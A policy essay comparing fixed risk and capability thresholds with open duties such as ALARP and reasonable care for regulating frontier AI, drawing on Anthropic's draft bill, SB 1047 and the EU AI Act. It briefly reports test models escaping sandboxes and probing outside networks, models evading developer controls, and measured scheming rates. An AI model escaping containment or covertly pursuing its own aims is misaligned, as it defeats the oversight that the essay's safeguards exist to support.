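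Commercial pressure pushes the executives to err towards accepting a risk. By the time they see the test results, they have a launch date, investors to satisfy and perhaps a rival's product to answer. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting a threshold beforehand makes this harder. A threshold works less well if the company can rewrite it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls for a "rules-based" federal law in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, partly because it says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all retreated from or sidestepped promises in their own frameworks. Schauer's argument therefore supports a threshold in legislation much more strongly than one in a company's own framework.

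A threshold can also restrain officials. An official who can block a model based on her own view of its risk could use that power to punish one company or favour another. ARI complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, offers legislators an option it calls "cabined discretion", under which an agency could act only on listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk. One such violation would be releasing a model after the developer or an independent evaluator had found that it posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would also have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards.

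But a poorly fitting threshold has different consequences when it restrains the government. A strict threshold on release that catches a harmless model delays a safe product, whereas a strict threshold on official action that misses a dangerous model leaves that model in use. The 1.8 calculation then supports the opposite conclusion, because the rule's own mistakes are now the more harmful ones. Supporters of a tight limit on the power to block need to show that officials would otherwise abuse it often or badly enough to outweigh the harm from dangerous models that the limit would keep in use.

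### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Safety regulators in other industries have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year exactly at that limit would average one such failure every 20 years.

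Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give two limits from the American nuclear regulator. Operators must show that, per reactor-year, the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. A country with 100 reactors exactly at both limits would average one damaged core a century and one large release every 10,000 years.

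Behrens and Özcan note that in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to demonstrate that their products are safe enough. AI developers mostly decide for themselves both how much risk is acceptable and whether their products are safe enough. This difference probably matters more to supporters of thresholds than the lack of a numerical limit, since a company that chooses its own limit can choose one that its product already meets.

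### From a risk limit to a capability test

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways of using a risk threshold for AI. In one, a developer uses the threshold directly to decide whether to release a model. The developer estimates the risk of release and, if it is above the threshold, adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Other industries mostly use risk thresholds this way.

The indirect method uses the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. It takes three steps:

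1. Somebody decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm.
3. They use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

From then on, the developer tests each new model for that capability and does not have to estimate the risk afresh every time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator decides no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts believe 20 groups a year attempt such an attack. A model reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance of success by 5 in a million, since 20 × 5 in a million is 1 in 10,000. The regulator then looks for a test score that corresponds to that much help and makes that score the capability threshold. A stronger model that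 adds 10 in a million per group would add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance. A filter that stops four in five groups from getting the model's help would cut this to 0.4 in 10,000, so the developer could release the model with the filter in place.

The weak point is the assumed number of groups. If 200 groups are trying, the threshold should be ten times stricter, and nobody running the capability tests would notice the mistake.

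Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They regard risk thresholds as more principled because these refer to the harm itself. A regulator can also express the danger from a cyberattack and from a pathogen in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one capability than from another. But there is little incident data on AI, and estimates of its risks, which rest largely on models and expert opinion, are considerably more uncertain than capability tests.

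For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests. Risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, because the public would suffer much of the harm and companies have weaker incentives to take it into account.

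This advice about measurement is sensible, but it gives up part of the benefit Schauer describes. If a company may disregard a crossed threshold because it distrusts the estimate, the threshold is only a rule of thumb, and commercial pressure can again affect the decision through arguments about the estimate. A legislature could recover some of the benefit by making the capability threshold binding and publishing the risk threshold as the reason for it. Developers would then have a fixed test to pass, and critics could still argue that the regulator had set it at the wrong level.

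### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. No federal agency or officer could suspend a model directly, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to do so. Anthropic has a direct interest in such limits, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

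The draft combines numbers and lists with several open terms.

| Part of the test | Fixed in the text | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people | How much harm the model would do, and which injuries are serious |
| Probability | Nothing | Whether the risk is "foreseeable" |
| Timing | Nothing | Whether the risk is "imminent" |
| Cause | Three listed causes | Whether the danger really comes from one of them |
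| Decision-maker | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Whether the evidence is strong enough |
| Evaluator's warning | 72 hours after completing the assessment | Whether there is an imminent risk to report |

Like California's definition of catastrophic risk, the draft sets a number for severity but not for likelihood. If an evaluator found a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would cause 10,000 deaths, the deaths would clearly exceed the threshold of 50, but a judge would still have to decide whether the risk was foreseeable.

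The word "imminent" could prove even more important. Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a risk threshold that counted only harm within 12 months would miss it. A judge who read "imminent" similarly could not stop a model that was already teaching someone to make a pathogen if the attack was still three years away.

California uses the same figures only to help determine what a developer must cover in its documents and reports, and the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", as in Anthropic's June framework. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, so it applies a stricter test to a much stronger power. That may be deliberate, since suspending a product that millions of people use is a drastic step.

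Safety advocates immediately objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would, and that evaluators could certify themselves (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state AI laws. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, federal preemption of that kind is far less likely now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress.

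Under Amodei's proposals of 30 November, as InfoCom describes them, the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities exceeded certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. An official would have to show what the model can do and how well its developer has protected it, which is easier than predicting an imminent disaster. Someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards matched the capabilities, unless the law listed the safeguards required at each level of capability.

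### Harms below the threshold

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people or to cause less than $1 billion in damage. It adds that the bill's list of causes omits fraud. If a model helped criminals steal $2 billion through fake investment schemes, the damage would exceed the threshold, but the government still could not block the model.

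The objection is right about blocking, but the draft would place other duties on developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists testing, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports among them. Anthropic also proposes in its framework that compliance should not protect a developer from liability under other law. If the final bill kept that principle, the families of ten people killed by a model could still sue. But they could sue only after the deaths, and the case for a power to block is that some harms are worth preventing.

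A severity threshold can also rank risks in a strange order. Suppose one model is almost certain to cause 40 deaths, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 60. Only the second could qualify for blocking under the draft, even though its expected number of deaths is 0.6 and the first model's is about 40.

Legislators could deal with much of this by adding thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators can set several thresholds, each with a different response. For instance, a credible risk of five deaths might require a developer to disable one feature, while a risk of more than 50 might justify suspending the whole model. The law would be longer, but officials could respond to smaller dangers and their discretion would remain limited.

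Business Today observes that recent incidents, including test models that escaped their sandboxes and probed outside networks, caused no catastrophic casualties or billion-dollar destruction. The draft's threshold may still be met, because its test concerns risk and an escape that harms nobody may reveal a serious one. But with no comparable disaster to point to, the government would have to persuade a judge with forecasts.

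### Where the numbers come from

A number can also look better founded than it is. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had weighed costs and benefits systematically. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, and the two countries are unlikely to value lives differently enough to explain that gap.

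Even a careful calculation can depend on a figure taken from another industry. Maritime regulators needed to decide how much benefit a shipping activity must bring to justify the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would be a suitable measure for AI, because it may leave out benefits such as scientific discoveries.

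A limit's strictness also depends on what it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate risk limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new figure looks more than three times as lenient but allows about the same total risk, since 3 × 30 is 90. An AI limit of "1 in 10,000" would be just as hard to interpret until the law stated which harms it counted, over what period, and whether it applied to total risk or only to the risk that a new model adds.

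Anthropic's draft sets $1 billion of damage alongside death or serious injury to 50 people. This implicitly equates each death or serious injury with $20 million of damage, and a serious injury with a death. These simplifications may be tolerable in a definition that sets out what developers write about, but they need a better defence when the definition determines whether a court can stop a dangerous model.

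Supporters can reply that a somewhat arbitrary number is often good enough. A speed limit of 70 mph has no great advantage over 68 or 72, but drivers benefit from having one figure that everybody knows. This argument works when the plausible values are close together and the danger rises gradually between them, but it is much weaker when respectable regulators' figures differ by a factor of 100,000.

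A better reply is that someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, even if the law gives no number. Any company that releases a frontier model accepts some risk on the public's behalf, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and usually doesn't say how much. If a regulator publishes a limit of 1 in 10,000 on weak grounds, critics can at least see the figure, ask for the reasoning and argue for 1 in a million.

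## The case for a duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so it mostly does without a figure for acceptable risk. A legislature could impose the same duty on AI developers before anyone agreed how much risk is acceptable, and the duty would still apply after a model had passed every existing test.

### From a roof fall to the 1974 Act

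The test for when an employer may stop adding precautions comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A miner died when an unsupported section of an underground roadway gave way. The law required mine owners to make roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. It lost because not every roadway needed shoring and the Board had to justify leaving this one unsupported.

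Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales. The owner puts the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. He escapes liability only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Asquith added that the owner must weigh the two before the accident, so a court deciding afterwards what the duty required asks what the owner should have concluded beforehand. An AI developer under such a duty would not be liable for a danger nobody could have foreseen.

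By 1970 British employers had a mass of detailed safety rules to follow. A government committee led by Lord Robens reviewed them and reported in 1972. It counted nine main groups of safety statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and concluded that there was too much law. Much of it was out of date or hard to follow, and its bulk encouraged managers and workers to think of safety as the inspectors' responsibility. The committee wanted one Act with general duties, supported by fewer regulations and by codes of practice.

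The Robens argument about outdated rules applies well to AI, since a rule about AI may be obsolete within a year or two. The part about 500 sets of regulations hardly applies, because AI developers don't yet face that many.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 largely followed the committee's plan. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them, with the same qualification, to run their business without exposing other people to risks to health or safety. Breaking either duty is a crime even if nobody is injured, because exposure to the risk is enough. Under section 40, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

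Section 3 is the better template for AI, since a frontier model mainly endangers the public rather than the developer's staff. The section's wording isn't limited to mines and factories, so in principle it could already apply to an AI laboratory in Britain whose work put people in physical danger.

### Why it might suit AI

A duty to do what is reasonably practicable becomes stricter as safeguards improve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They reported that a new training method cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. Once such a method is public and reasonably cheap, a developer under this duty has to adopt it, find something as good, or explain why using it would be grossly disproportionate. A developer that only had to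 stay below a fixed capability threshold could ignore the method, because it changes how the model tends to behave without changing its capabilities.

The duty also covers harms that a threshold leaves out, such as the 40 near-certain deaths that fall below the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. A developer would have to take any precaution against them that was not grossly disproportionate to the risk. The duty also takes account of the setting in which people use a model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who might be trying to cause it. A developer weighing its precautions case by case would have to treat a model it offers to 50 vetted hospitals differently from the same model with its weights available online.

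Developers know far more than any regulator about how their models work and what safeguards cost. The burden of proof in section 40 gives them a reason to share that knowledge. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard costs either $4 million or $16 million, and only the developer knows which. A regulator that had to prove the safeguard practicable would struggle to find out. If the developer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable, a developer facing the higher cost will want to produce its engineers' estimates and invoices, and the regulator can infer that a developer that produces nothing probably faces the lower cost. Some developers will exaggerate, but a regulator can check a detailed claim more easily than it can estimate the cost itself.

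Finally, legislators can impose the duty without first agreeing on a numerical limit, which is useful when reputable regulators' limits for the same kind of accident differ by a factor of 100,000. But someone still has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces risk and decide whether its burden is grossly disproportionate to that reduction, so the disagreement about numbers recurs later for each safeguard.

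### What researchers have proposed

The most developed argument for reasonableness in AI law concerns Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or help run a power grid. It does not cover general-purpose models as such. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, call this requirement unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard and the text gives no reason to stop.

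Fraser and Bello y Villarino base this partly on European experience with medical devices. In 2010 the European Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers consider costs, and the standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risk regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers came to show compliance by citing the "state of the art", which seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry. They expect the same in AI, where good practice would largely be whatever the biggest companies do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, in order to keep up with OpenAI. A duty that sounded stricter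 than the British one could therefore end up following industry practice.

They would instead judge precautions by the four factors that common-law courts use in negligence cases: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs, and how far it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. They would not give cost and risk equal weight, and would resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. They suggest ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". They also want a public regulator to guide these judgements, with help from the people affected, because they doubt that engineers or standards bodies have the legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear.

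The final Act uses Parliament's phrase and requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable. It doesn't mention gross disproportion. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless interprets the Act using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, under which risk managers usually sort risks into three bands. Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, some are tolerable only once reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, and some are low enough to leave alone. Teichmann matches these bands to the Act's prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk uses. He concludes that providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and that they should not deploy a system whose remaining risk is still unacceptable. He also proposes adjusting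 requirements such as human oversight and cybersecurity to the severity and uncertainty of each risk.

The comparison is helpful, but it probably overstates the Act's resemblance to British law. ALARP's bands sort risks by size, while the Act's tiers sort systems by use, so a well-protected hiring system and a poorly protected one fall in the same tier. "Technically feasible" also sets a different limit on how far risk must be reduced than "reasonably practicable" does, since a safeguard can be feasible and still cost a hundred times what it is worth.

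Feakins and colleagues apply ALARP to frontier models. They want developers to maintain a safety case throughout a model's life, not just before release, and to record what they did about each remaining risk. In their example, the training data contains some knowledge useful for making weapons. The developer can't remove all of it, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds another method because the refusal training is imperfect. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and may deploy the model when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

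Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious. They list ALARP among the established ways of deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and find that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which makes it harder to tie safeguards to actual harms. But they warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. They pose questions for others to answer, including how to define acceptance criteria that relate to harm, and do not endorse ALARP or any other solution for AI.

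### A safeguard that costs three times its benefit

An example shows how serious their warning is. Suppose a developer believes one of its models has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A new monitoring system would halve that chance and cost $30 million a year. The expected harm is $10 billion ÷ 500 = $20 million a year, so halving it is worth $10 million a year, and the system costs three times its benefit.

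The 1974 Act does not fix the disproportion factor D, which determines whether that is gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British safety regulators suggested factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With D at 2, the developer could refuse the monitoring system, since $30 million is more than 2 × $10 million. With D at 10, it would have to install the system at any price up to $100 million. A 1 in 500 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster would be very high for a nuclear plant, so the larger factor seems more suitable and the developer should probably install the system.

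But nobody can estimate the risk from a frontier model that well. Suppose the true risk could be ten times lower or higher than the estimate.

| True yearly chance of the harm | Benefit of halving it | Cost ÷ benefit | Must the developer install the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $1 million | 30 | No, even with D at 10 |
| 1 in 500 | $10 million | 3 | Depends on D |
| 1 in 50 | $100 million | 0.3 | Yes, even with D at 1 |

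The ratio runs from 30 to 0.3, a range wide enough to support either conclusion about whether the duty requires the expense. A developer that wants to avoid the expense can hire an expert who accepts the estimate in the first row, and a regulator can hire one who accepts the estimate in the last. Poor measurement therefore weakens this duty as well as fixed thresholds, and anyone who prefers the duty because AI risk is hard to quantify has to explain how a court would choose a row.

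One answer is to average the rows. If all three are equally likely, the expected benefit is ($1 million + $10 million + $100 million) ÷ 3 = $37 million, and the system is worth buying even on an ordinary cost-benefit test. The average is far above the middle row's $10 million because that figure understates the benefit by $90 million if it is ten times too low, but overstates it by only $9 million if it is ten times too high. If the developer instead gives the last row a 5% chance and the middle row the other 95%, the expected benefit is $14.5 million and the ratio is about 2. The result still depends on a guess, now about how likely each row is, and a court can ask the developer to defend it.

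Ziosi and colleagues mention another method, robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does well in most of them. In this example, installing the system wastes at most $29 million a year, and leaving it out forgoes up to $70 million. This comparison favours installing it and doesn't require an estimate of how likely each row is. The method is common in planning for climate risks, but its value for frontier AI is largely untested.

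The burden of proof may matter more than either calculation. Suppose D is 10 and the court considers the three rows equally likely. A developer that has to prove gross disproportion will fail, because only the first row supports it. If the regulator instead had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reasonably practicable, as prosecutors usually must in criminal cases, the regulator would also fail, because there is a one in three chance that the system was not. When the evidence is this weak, a legislature decides many cases by choosing who has to prove what.

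### Reasonable care in California and the Senate

American proposals for an open-ended AI duty use the terms "reasonable care" or "duty of care", which usually require less than the British duty despite the similar wording. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic American formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947): a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This sets D at 1. A developer that refused the $30 million monitoring system on the 1 in 500 estimate would therefore have taken reasonable care, but would have broken a reasonably practicable duty with D at 3 or more.

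Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that, in practice, judges rarely do the algebra and mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between precaution and risk, in either direction. Some juries would surely want the monitoring system. But someone suing for negligence must normally prove that the precautions were inadequate, and must usually have suffered harm first. The British duty reverses the burden of proof and applies before anybody is hurt.

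SB 1047, the Californian bill of 2024, would have created the clearest duty of reasonable care for frontier AI. Its final version required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance", which legislators softened in August 2024 after the industry objected. A court judging a developer's care would have had to consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. That comparison would have put pressure on a company that lagged behind its rivals, but much less if every company did too little.

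Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to its scope threshold, because it selected models by their size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a developer was deploying a system in a high-risk setting. A duty that depended on the actual risk could have addressed that complaint. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, kept a compute threshold and left out the duty of care.

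The idea returned in Washington in September 2026, when Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

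These two descriptions could lead to different laws. A duty about goals would be fairly easy to satisfy, because a developer might design a model with the goal of preventing catastrophe and still skip an obvious safeguard. A duty to prove reasonable steps on request is closer to section 40, because the developer has to produce the evidence. It would be stricter still if the law also treated a missing or inadequate answer as a breach.

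| | 1974 Act | SB 1047 | Senate talks, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer may stop | When going further would be grossly disproportionate | When it has taken reasonable care | After "reasonable" steps, which negotiators had not publicly defined |
| Who has to show it | The accused | The state, when it sues | The developer, if the commerce secretary asks |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Vetoed in 2024 | Not enacted |

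Despite the talks, senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. When Democrats take over in January, Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they led the negotiations. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

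A new bill may not contain a duty of care. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that relies on federal technical standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, argues for a trigger for government action that is as "black-and-white as possible", citing the same concern that officials would use their discretion to punish companies. That concern is a weaker objection to a duty that a court enforces with fines, because an official who misused the duty would have to persuade a judge and could not take a product off the market.

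President Trump has also suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a bill that every Democrat supported would still need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

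### When the possible harm is enormous

Critics can object that an open duty has no natural stopping point when the possible harm is large enough. Feakins and colleagues themselves raise the problem that if there is even a negligible chance that a model could cause human extinction, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk. They reply that ALARP lets a risk owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate. This does not answer the objection, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no finite effort can be disproportionate to that.

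The duty can only work if the harm has a finite value. Suppose a regulator values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, which makes extinction a loss of $80,000 trillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then be worth $80,000, and a developer could refuse to pay $30 million for it. The duty therefore limits what a developer must spend. But if the same safeguard cut the chance by one in a billion, it would be worth $80 million and become compulsory, and nobody can determine by testing which of the two reductions it achieves.

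A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that a safeguard works. A filter that stops half of the dangerous requests in realistic tests has a measurable effect, even if the overall risk is unknown. A developer with a limited number of engineers should build that filter before one that stops one dangerous request in a thousand. The regulator can therefore rank safeguards without putting a monetary value on extinction, although the ranking does not determine how far down the list a developer must go.

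Sacrifices can also be very large. Suppose that delaying a model by a year would hold back medical research and so lose 10,000 lives, or $100 billion at the same value per life. If the delay cut the chance of extinction by one in ten million, that reduction would be worth $8 billion, and the developer could refuse to delay even with D at 10. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's fourth factor, the usefulness of the activity, allows for such losses. It also gives every developer a reason to claim that its next model will cure diseases, so a court should expect evidence for the benefits as well as the risks.

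Some risk managers raise D as the risk grows, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI because its worst outcomes are unlikely but extremely grave. Extra caution makes sense for such outcomes, but raising D counts severity twice. If the possible harm in the monitoring example rose from $10 billion to $100 billion, the benefit would rise from $10 million to $100 million even if D stayed the same. Raising D from 3 to 10 as well would increase the most a developer must spend from $30 million to $1 billion, about 33 times as much for a harm ten times as large. For catastrophic risks, a fixed D with a separate allowance for uncertainty would be easier to defend.

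Sometimes the critics' conclusion is correct. If a model has a 1 in 50 chance of killing a million people, almost every safeguard that works is reasonable, and the developer should be spending billions. The case is more worrying when the developer has already spent billions, has taken every reasonably practicable precaution short of abandoning the model, and still faces a 1 in 100 chance. The duty alone would then allow the release, unless a court counted abandoning the model as another precaution.

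## The case for combining thresholds with open duties

A legislature that wants to stop the release of a model with a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people can keep the open duty and add a fixed limit. Developers would then have to take every reasonably practicable precaution, and still could not release a model whose remaining risk was above a stated figure. ALARP's top band, for intolerable risks, already works as such a limit.

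A legislature can also write some requirements as rules and others as principles, and change the mix over time, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. For now, they recommend that legislators impose broad principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers applied them. A developer might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough) before each release, and officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile hire people who could judge safety cases. As good practices emerged, regulators would turn more of them into rules.

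American nuclear regulation moved the other way. Regulators began with detailed requirements, but operators found these burdensome, and they did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied more on principles. Schuett and colleagues note an important difference from AI, where companies know more than regulators. The military had developed nuclear technology first, so nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry and could at least attempt detailed rules.

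### Safety frameworks and model reports

Schuett and colleagues use two sets of four questions to choose a form for each requirement. The first set puts an upper limit on how specific the requirement should be: how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely firms' interests match the public's. The second set determines whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes technical standards should supply the detail, based on each body's expertise and interests, how easily it can update the text, and how well a higher body can supervise it.

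They apply the questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its 2023 AI summit. Two of the nine get nearly opposite answers.

| | Keeping a safety framework | Reporting on models |
|---|---|---|
| What people know | Little: experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities | Quite a lot: governments know roughly what to ask for, and many developers already publish model cards |
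| Main reason for the answer | A detailed rule could soon be wrong | Firms want to protect their intellectual property, so they may say too little |
| Who should supply the detail | Mostly developers, under a regulator's supervision | Mostly the regulator |
| How specific the law should be | Rather abstract | Quite specific |

On this view, a statute should require every frontier developer to have a safety framework and describe its purpose and main parts, but shouldn't yet set the capability thresholds or prescribe the tests. California's SB 53 does roughly that. It also sets a precise deadline for incident reports, which suits a fixed rule. But it leaves out close supervision, the more expensive part of the recommendation, since no California official has to decide whether a framework is good enough.

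### Seven assumptions, two years later

The case for starting with principles rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if any assumption fails. Five of the seven still look sound in late 2026.

Frontier risks remain poorly understood and keep changing, as the recent sandbox escapes showed. Developers are still best placed to invent safeguards. Even ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for much stricter federal control, says they have the deepest technical expertise. Regulators still lack expertise and information. The largest developers can cope with legal uncertainty, although they would like less of it.

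Developers' interests also still differ from the public's, as their retreats from earlier safety promises suggest. But Schuett and colleagues admit that this assumption doesn't clearly favour either rules or principles. A firm that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the wording of a rule. The assumption mainly supports close supervision under either.

The assumption that safety practices are immature is now only partly true. CSIS finds four measures recurring in American and foreign frontier AI laws: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Legislators therefore largely agree on which measures to require, and could write rules requiring a document for each, but they agree much less on how much mitigation is enough.

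The remaining assumption, that regulators can assess a developer's practices better than they can prescribe them, is the most doubtful. AI evaluators have few settled methods for making such assessments. An engineer who could not design a bridge may still be able to check somebody else's load calculations, because bridge engineers share methods for calculating loads.

Schuett and colleagues themselves describe the difficulty in their discussion of elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and further training to find out what a model can do. They argue that each developer's staff are uniquely placed to do this for its models. If a developer reported a score of 10% on a test of pathogen design when better elicitation would have produced 40%, nothing in the report would reveal the difference. A regulator would have to repeat the test with people about as skilled as the developer's, and those people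 could probably help write a decent rule too.

Each major decision also needs its own assessment. If a thorough assessment took ten specialists three months, an agency with 40 specialists could complete 16 a year. It would fall behind an industry making 20 major decisions a year and have nobody left to write rules. ARI similarly expects that the government could keep the necessary expertise but probably could not examine every developer and risk continuously as the industry grows.

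The assumption may hold for a well-staffed regulator that can test models itself. A weak regulator would be better at enforcing simple rules, even rough ones, about reporting, record-keeping and the security of model weights. If a legislature imposes broad principles before anyone can check compliance, developers are left to judge their own.

### Four ways to combine the forms

SB 1047 used a threshold to limit who owed an open duty of reasonable care. A small company could tell from its computing bills that the duty didn't apply, without paying a lawyer.

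The open duty also makes an over-inclusive threshold less damaging. If a law bans every model above a threshold and 20 of those models are harmless, the public loses 20 useful products. If the law instead imposes a duty to reduce risk, the developers of those 20 models mainly have to show there is little risk to reduce, which would cost $10 million at $500,000 each. But this design doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because its developer owes no duty. A legislature using it should therefore set the threshold on the low side, as the EU did at 10^25 FLOP.

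The EU's AI Act also lets a provider contest its classification. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The provider may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification and the provider has the full duties. This rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, which has the best information and will usually argue only when it has a reasonable case. Other providers can still rely on the threshold. But if most providers contest their classification, the Commission will have to judge each of their models individually, and the threshold will no longer save that work.

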